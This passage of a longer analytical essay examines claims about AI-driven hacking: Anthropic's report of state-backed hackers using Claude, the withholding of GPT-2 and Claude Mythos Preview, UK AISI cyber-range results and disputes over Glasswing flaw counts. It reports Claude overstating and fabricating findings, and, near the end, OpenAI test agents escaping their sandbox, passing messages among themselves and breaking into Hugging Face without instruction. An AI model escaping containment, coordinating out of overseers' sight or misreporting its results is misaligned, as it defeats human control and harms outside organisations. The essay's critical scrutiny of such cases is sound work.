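On 13 November 2025, about two weeks after MIT withdrew its ransomware paper, the AI company Anthropic announced that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. Anthropic had better evidence than the MIT researchers because it held records of the hackers' requests to Claude. But nobody outside the company could read those records, and Anthropic sells Claude.

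### What Anthropic claimed

The full report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002. Anthropic detected it in mid-September and spent ten days mapping the operation and closing accounts. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

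The hackers ran Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs by itself, inside a larger system of their own. People chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, stopping at a few points for a person's approval. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work and believed the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran mostly without people.

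Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence" but did not explain why in its report. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets fit the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose. The working hours are weak evidence because other people work them too. The overlap with known hackers would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

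Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). China would probably have denied the accusation either way, so the denial is weak evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would more naturally use a private model than an American service whose owner could monitor it, and guessed that the hackers wanted to be seen. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave the company's answer in sworn testimony to Congress in December. He said the hackers used an American model because American models were the best, according to the transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*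 (2026).

MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, lists the campaign as the work of a "likely China nexus" group. Its entries for the individual techniques are based on Anthropic's report, so the listing is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic also reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The admission makes the rest of the account somewhat more credible, because Anthropic sells Claude for professional work and gains little by telling customers that Claude invents results.

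Anthropic ends the report by making a case for its product. It says it should keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way because the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It adds that its investigators used Claude heavily on this case, and advises security teams to try AI in their work. Safe Security's ransomware paper ended with similar advice.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

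Anthropic published a shorter account on its website on the same day as the full report, and Graham repeated the figure to Congress a month later. The percentage was the same each time, but what it measured changed.

| Where the figure appears | What Claude did 80 to 90 percent of |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report | "tactical operations", or "all tactical work" |
| Anthropic, web summary | "the campaign" |
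| House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham's spoken testimony | work that people previously had to do |
| House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham's written testimony | the campaign's "tasks" |

Claude's share of the tasks can differ greatly from its share of the labour or of the whole campaign. Anthropic says it judged Claude's share from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it gives no formula. If it counted requests or tasks, one routine scan may have counted as much as choosing a target.

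The full report includes two tables that compare Claude's working time with the operator's. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the working time in these examples was between 86 and 99 percent, which is mostly higher than Anthropic's overall figure. That figure therefore probably doesn't measure time, unless the examples are unusually favourable.

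Neither table includes the work of building the system in which Claude ran. Klein told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the operation. CyberScoop also counted at least four stages at which a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to work. For example, after listing a target's systems, Claude did not move to the next step "until the human reviews". Klein said this was why Anthropic had not called the attack fully automatic.

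Claude's share of the work depends heavily on whether building the framework is counted. Suppose people spent 320 hours building it, and each target then took five hours of Claude's time and twenty minutes of a person's. Over 30 targets, Claude would have done 94 percent of the work on the intrusions but only 31 percent of the work on the whole project. If the hackers used the same framework on 300 targets, Claude's share of the whole project would rise to 78 percent. A high figure for the intrusions can therefore be correct but still give a poor idea of how much skilled labour a first campaign requires.

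Klein and Graham estimated, more usefully, that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Using one operator instead of ten is a 90 percent reduction, which fits the published range, although Anthropic does not say that it reached the figure this way. Their estimate is also preliminary and leaves out the people who built the framework.

Anthropic's main evidence that Claude was acting by itself was the speed of its requests. Anthropic's web summary at first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the error at the foot of the page. The original rate was at least hundreds of times too high. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing, but ordinary scanning programs also send many requests a second. Speed therefore shows that the attack was automated, but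 not that a model was making the decisions. Anthropic also cited the fact that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files and not just giving advice.

### No public indicators

Security companies that report an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, technical traces such as addresses or file signatures that let others check whether the same attacker reached their systems. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, who had criticized the MIT paper a few weeks earlier, said this "strongly suggests they don't want to be called out", as quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information.

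A security specialist who writes as djnn objected that readers could not learn from Anthropic's report which tools the hackers had used, what they had taken, who was at risk or how to recognise an AI agent on a network. The Stack, which quoted djnn, pointed to two reports from the previous month that had done better. The security firm Volexity had published indicators for a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using AI, and explained why this is hard to judge. OpenAI had matched the behaviour of hackers on its service to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques.

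Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with whom it had agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham told Congress the same, adding that the recipients included other leading AI companies. Private sharing may well have helped those companies defend themselves, but it did not help readers judge the claim.

Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack and, unlike the harshest critics, did not suggest that the company had made it up. But she said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the output was. Without such details, she said, defenders would find it harder to learn from the case.

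This objection has held up well. Anthropic's next large collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), included indicators for several groups. One case, a Russian espionage operation, overlapped with a method that Microsoft had described independently in July. Anthropic could therefore publish such evidence in at least some cases. But the new indicators concern other attackers, and no victim or outside investigator seems to have publicly confirmed the account of GTG-1002.

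Beaumont's suspicion about Anthropic's motive does not follow from the missing indicators. A company with a genuine case might withhold them to protect victims or to avoid warning the attackers. Their absence left the claim unverified, which is a good reason for caution but not evidence that the claim was false.

### Familiar tools

Beaumont also complained that the hackers had invented nothing. He wrote that the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", and that the effect on defenders should probably be zero. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that many researchers compared AI with hacking toolkits that had been in use for decades without making attacks much worse. Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if only a few of 30 attempts succeeded. Answering that requires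 knowing how many of the same targets a human team would have breached.

Anthropic's claim was about who operated the tools, and it never disputed the point about the tools themselves. It reported that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source software, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks themselves "trivial and not scary". He was worried, however, that the AI had largely directed the sequence of steps by itself.

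In September 2026 Anthropic still reported that none of its cases depended on an entirely new kind of technique. It argued that AI had reduced the effort attacks require, because one person could handle many victims at once. The same cases weaken Beaumont's conclusion that existing defences would be enough. The Russian group used AI agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever a security product recognised it. A Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search for unknown software flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Beaumont was right about the tools in the 2025 case but underestimated how much such automation would matter.

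### Could a model do this?

Some critics doubted that any model could do what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked Ars Technica why attackers would get good results 90 percent of the time when everyone else got flattery, refusals and nonsense. Ars Technica wrote that automating a complex chain of tasks with so little human help "remains elusive".

There was already evidence against this view. CyberScoop mentions the startup XBOW's AI tool, which had topped the leaderboards of programmes that pay for finding software flaws, and the New York University prototype that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. In December the security investor Michael Coates told Congress about a new Stanford test on a live network, in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers. None of this showed that Claude had run the GTG-1002 intrusions,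 but it made a flat denial hard to defend.

By late 2026 the denial could no longer be defended. Anthropic described a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude against 42 organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. In another case, criminals copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from the systems of over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic had an interest in these accounts too. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that Anthropic used the same publication to accuse seven competing Chinese labs of copying Claude's outputs. But the evidence no longer came only from Anthropic. Sysdig had reported the JadePuffer extortion case in June, and in July OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

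Success in 2026 does not prove that AI's share of the work was 80 to 90 percent in September 2025, because models improved greatly in between. Several academics had made the narrower criticism that the report overstated AI's role. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University told Live Science that much of the story was plausible but probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described a "hybrid model", in which people supervised the critical decisions, and thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies.

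Later evidence has not settled their doubt about the number but has made it less important. Anthropic's 2026 cases ranged from Claude as a programming assistant to agents running for days with little supervision. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so greater autonomy does not by itself mean greater harm. Free software also now supplies much of the framework that Klein had called the hardest part to build, which reduces the skilled labour an attacker needs.

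### Was it marketing?

Daniel Card, a British security researcher, called the report "marketing guff", and another consultant described it as "90% Flex 10% Value". The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, had boasted in a post that a Claude model could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. The model appeared, on inspection, to have invented both the flaw and its fix. Clinton said the post was for a broad audience of non-experts.

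Anthropic stood to gain from a story in which its model did the work of ten skilled hackers. But the story also reflected badly on the company, because customers and governments learned from it that spies had got past Claude's safeguards and used it to enter government agencies. At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner pressed Graham on why detection had taken about two weeks. A company that only wanted publicity could have chosen a safer subject, but mixed motives are common, and no later event can show which motive prevailed.

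The differences between Anthropic's two accounts are better evidence of threat inflation than guesses about motive. Where the full report referred to "tactical work", the web summary referred to "the campaign". The summary also initially gave a request rate that was far too high, and it said that Claude "occasionally" passed off public information as secret, while the full report said that Claude "frequently" overstated its findings. All three differences made Claude look more capable, and Anthropic corrected only the request rate. The summary therefore inflated the threat, and far more people were likely to read it than the full report. Informed outsiders disagreed about the full report's central claim. Wilkes accepted that the AI had largely directed the attack, while Ajao and Mitrokotsa thought that Anthropic had probably overstated the AI's autonomy. Given this disagreement, the evidence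 of the time does not clearly show that the full report also inflated the threat.

### How politicians and rivals used the case

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded to the announcement by calling for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies were trying to shape the rules to suit themselves. LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

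LeCun also had a stake in the debate, because his employer, Meta, had released models that anyone could download and run, and strict rules on such models would have hurt it. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reported that he was preparing to leave the company, but his position did not depend on his job. He was still campaigning for open models in 2026, when TechCentral.ie reported that he had compared limits on access to AI with a ban on the printing press.

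LeCun had already made this charge two years before the report, when he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of seeking regulatory capture (Tech Newsday, *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*, 2023). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of the same thing on 14 October 2025 (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Since both men held this view before GTG-1002 became public, their view is not evidence about whether the report was accurate.

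The commercial interest that LeCun described is real. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Amodei has argued that open models are harder to keep safe because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he denied ever having advocated a ban. But by then Anthropic was the most prominent company that had not signed an industry letter defending open models. Anthropic did not ask for limits on open models in the GTG-1002 report, and the case is an awkward one to cite in favor of closed models, since the hackers had misused one. Graham still used it to argue for closed models at the hearing, saying that Anthropic could detect and stop the hackers only because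 they had to use its systems.

The House Committee on Homeland Security at first described the case more carefully than Anthropic had. Its request for testimony, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the campaign "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". At the hearing, Josh Brecheen, a subcommittee chairman, described attacks with "little to no human interaction", and Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered attack by China "against our country". Afterwards, Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* referred to about 30 US targets, although Anthropic had said that the targets were spread around the world and Graham's written statement had mentioned foreign governments and global companies. Even CyberScoop's sceptical article opened by saying that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations,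 although Anthropic had reported 30 targets and only a handful of breaches.

The case also entered the dispute over chip exports. President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, and Magaziner cited the attack as a reason to withhold them. Graham urged Congress to keep the export controls, warning that China could otherwise train models as good as America's at hacking but without their safeguards. The controls would protect American networks if Graham was right, and they would also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

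## Models held back as dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

The hackers in the GTG-1002 case used a version of Claude that anyone could buy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and refused to sell it to the public because it was too good at breaking into software. A company that withholds a model gives up sales but also advertises the model's power, so outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic was being careful or promoting itself. OpenAI had faced the same suspicion seven years earlier over GPT-2, a far weaker model.

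### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing English. It released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many headlines left out this uncertainty and described a text generator too dangerous to release.

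Researchers ridiculed OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while preventing others from reproducing its work. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two researchers from Brown University had trained and published a copy of similar size.

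OpenAI's November report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), said that the company's staff had seen people on public forums discuss misusing GPT-2 but had found no evidence that anyone was doing so. The report also gave some support to the original worry. Readers in a Cornell University survey found the full model's text fairly credible, and extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

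The lack of misuse does not show that OpenAI had inflated the threat. Its February statement was about what people might do with the full model, which hardly anyone could use until late that year. Its staff also could not see misuse outside public forums. But GPT-2 became the standard example of a false alarm, and critics brought it up when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Dario Amodei co-authored the original GPT-2 paper.

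### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

To break into software, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that could be used to do harm, and then develop an exploit, a working method of using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, claimed a large advance in both, saying AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans". In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

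Anthropic expected others to have models with these abilities soon, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Project Glasswing was its plan to let defenders use the model first. The eleven partners at launch included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company added about 150 more organisations in June.

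Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but said it hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that one of the main reasons for restricting the model was its ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks.

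### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic gave up immediate sales of its best model, so the restriction was partly against its interest. It also promised $4 million in donations and up to $100 million in free use of the model. The free use probably cost Anthropic less than the list price, and it introduced large companies to a product they would later have to pay for, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model generated.

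Many of the partners also had something to gain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their cloud services, and they and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against hackers. Anthropic sells to security teams, and its *Defense at the pace threats now demand* cites Mythos Preview's capabilities as a reason defences built on last year's assumptions "are already behind".

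Anthropic was also a private company preparing to sell shares, which it did in November 2026 at a valuation of about $2 trillion (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*). Nobody can say how much of that value came from Mythos Preview's reputation, but a company preparing to sell shares profits when investors believe it has the most capable model.

### The sceptics' arguments

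Critics first objected that they could check very little. Anthropic described a few flaws that the software's developers had already fixed. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that is computed from a document but cannot be used to reconstruct it. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. Until then, the hash shows only that Anthropic wrote something down, not that the flaw is real or serious.

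In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who did not doubt some of the results but said nobody outside could evaluate the model or tell what role people had played in the discoveries. Nine days after the launch, CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported that outsiders could trace to the project only one entry in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software flaws. Developers normally get weeks or months to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it, so a low count in mid-April was to be expected even if every claim was true, although the headline made it sound damning.

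A second argument was that cheaper models could find the same flaws. AISLE, a startup that sells AI tools for finding such flaws, reported that even some small, freely available models recognised several of those Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had picked out the relevant code for them, which removed much of the difficulty of searching a whole operating system. Still, the result shows that an attacker or defender with a good way of choosing which code to examine might not need Mythos Preview.

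The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the scarcity helped Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and said the press had repeated Anthropic's claims until it was common wisdom that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, "which is just not true". The Shostack + Friends Blog suggested that the jump might have come from spending more on computing, not from a better model, and asked for figures on how many flaws each model finds per unit of electricity.

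Some people who had helped to spread the alarm also had doubts. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk. The organisation had published a video about Mythos Preview days after the launch, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on the question.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos Preview before the launch and does not profit from its sales. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

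The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment.

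In AISI's test, the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the range, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The version in this first test was also weaker than the one that Anthropic's partners received. AISI later tested a newer version, and it has since moved to harder ranges:

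| Reported | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | Cooling Tower | none |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
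| December 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which gave the May results, also reports the length of tasks that models could complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February, the institute had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend substantially, although the institute had only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on.

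Zero Energy, the range in the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security than the earlier ranges, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route open. The quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

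These results support Anthropic's April prediction that others would soon have similar abilities. GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones within weeks, and within eight months another OpenAI model was defeating a much harder network every time.

### Epoch AI's review

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, collected the public evidence on both skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index includes AISI's tests, so the two sources partly overlap.

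Epoch also explained why some critics had seen no difference between the two models. Some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, and others relied on tests in which both models scored close to the maximum, which cannot show how far apart they are. Newer, harder tests showed a large gap.

Epoch found the evidence on finding flaws much less clear, because the best models had nearly mastered every suitable test. It found that serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching, so the increase does not show that the new model was better at finding flaws than earlier ones.

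Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, allowed a fairer comparison because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though Epoch points out that partners with free access were not neutral.

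Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation, while its advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The press coverage Schneier criticised therefore went further than the evidence, but so did his flat statement that the model was no better at finding flaws. Anthropic's best-supported claim, about exploits, was a main reason for restricting the model, but much of the launch's impact came from the thousands of flaws found, which are weaker evidence of a large advance.

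### How many flaws were fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners said they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and repair them. Anthropic also began publishing a ledger of the flaws it had found in open-source software.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, examined the ledger in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's full breakdown of the 7,349 entries as of 2 November:

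| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Garrity compared the 217 fixes with Anthropic's total of 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". The fixes equal 0.6 percent of that total. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the total as every suspected flaw that Claude identified, before anyone had checked it. This makes it a poor denominator, because maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them.

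The number of fixes is also in dispute. Anthropic (2026) keeps a separate dashboard, which on the same date listed 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers and 629 repaired, or 12 percent. In May, the dashboard had shown 97 repaired out of 1,596, or 6 percent, according to a post on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026). VulnCheck used the ledger for its statement that only 15 more flaws were fixed between September and November. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count of repairs rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) had quoted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity was right to complain that the two sets of figures did not match, since Anthropic had published both.

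*Glasswing*, a German review of the dispute (Cornelißen, 2026), adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article by promoting its products, which Cornelißen thinks may explain the harsh tone.

Other criticisms are better supported. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of findings were real, but this figure covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed. It also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. In October Anthropic began to send unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moved the work of checking from Anthropic to volunteers. Curl received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 its maintainers published, they had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor,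 and not yet decided on nine.

Severity ratings also depend on who makes them. Claude rated 91.5 percent of the findings that maintainers had reviewed by September as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. The security firms that Anthropic hired agreed much more closely with Claude. By November they had rated 1,868 findings and called 1,411 of them high or critical, compared with Claude's 1,430. Those 1,411 are good evidence that Mythos Preview and its sister models found many serious flaws, but they do not by themselves confirm the "thousands" Anthropic announced in April. The maintainers, who know their own software best, might rate fewer of them as high or critical.

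### What the year's totals show about harm

The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady while the total grows, the number of exploited flaws grows too. At 1.4 percent, 50,000 flaws include about 700 that attackers used, and 100,000 include about 1,400. Like the yearly counts of AI incidents, these counts don't measure harm, and the total depends heavily on how hard people looked. Attackers also keep using flaws from earlier years. Developers can repair a flaw once it is recorded, so a rising count may mean that software is becoming safer.

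Anthropic is known to have found few of these flaws. VulnCheck credited it with 442 entries in the CVE catalogue, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting two of them. Garrity took this as evidence against the "danger narrative". At the general rate, attackers would have exploited about six of the 442, so two is low, but the numbers are too small to prove much. More importantly, Anthropic had told the developers about these flaws before publishing them, a practice meant to keep attackers from using them. As with the software repairs before 2000, a low figure could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the precautions worked.

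In April, Anthropic described the danger as attackers getting the model itself. AISI's tests and Epoch's index support the claim that the model was highly capable. But we don't know how much damage it would have caused if the public had been able to use it, because Anthropic did not release it.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said Fable 5's safeguards would pass some requests to a weaker model.

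Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to sell models of this class once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 had safeguards that the Glasswing partners' model did not. The short interval therefore does not by itself show that the April warning was insincere. The company also still treats use without these safeguards as dangerous. Since October, security professionals who want a model with fewer blocks have had to apply for one of three levels of access.

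The release weakens the popular story that Anthropic had built something too dangerous for the public to use at all. The April restriction provided time, as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had done. Anthropic used it to develop safeguards, and its partners used it to repair software. Since June, protection has depended on how well those safeguards work. If hackers could get past them as easily as GTG-1002 got past Claude's in 2025, the danger Anthropic described in April would return.

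### Why the restriction also prevented checking

To test Anthropic's claims fully, an outsider would have needed the model without its safeguards and the details of unpatched flaws. An attacker would want the same things, so Anthropic could not give them to every sceptic without creating the danger it was warning about. Withholding them protected the public but also kept it from checking whether it needed protection. A company that had exaggerated the danger could have given the same reason for secrecy.

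The problem shrinks over time, because Anthropic can publish each flaw once it is fixed, and readers can then check the details against the hash. But this evidence arrives months after the headlines, and even in November most of the ledger's entries still did not name the affected software. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so outsiders have to trust the company about when it found a flaw.

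Testers who can keep secrets offer a quicker check. AISI was able to examine Mythos Preview before the launch without giving attackers access to the model, and it published results that included the model's failures. This kind of testing works best if the tester receives the same version as customers, which did not happen at first, and if the company does not decide what the tester may publish. The tests also have to address the question in dispute. AISI tested whether the model could attack a network, but Schneier and Anthropic disagreed about how many more flaws it finds than an older model given the same budget, and nobody independent has tested that.

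## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face: how the account changed

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it feared what attackers would do with it. Three months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no attacker had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. They got out of their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a tested model away from outside systems, and reached the internet. They then used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems and copy some private data and code.

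OpenAI held most of the evidence and released it in stages over five weeks. The technical report it published on 26 August has the fullest chronology and shows what staff already knew when OpenAI gave each earlier account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through that service. Around this time an internal team notices forbidden internet access and agents exchanging messages |
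| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. Staff find the compromise and rebuild the service |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
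| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

### Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July

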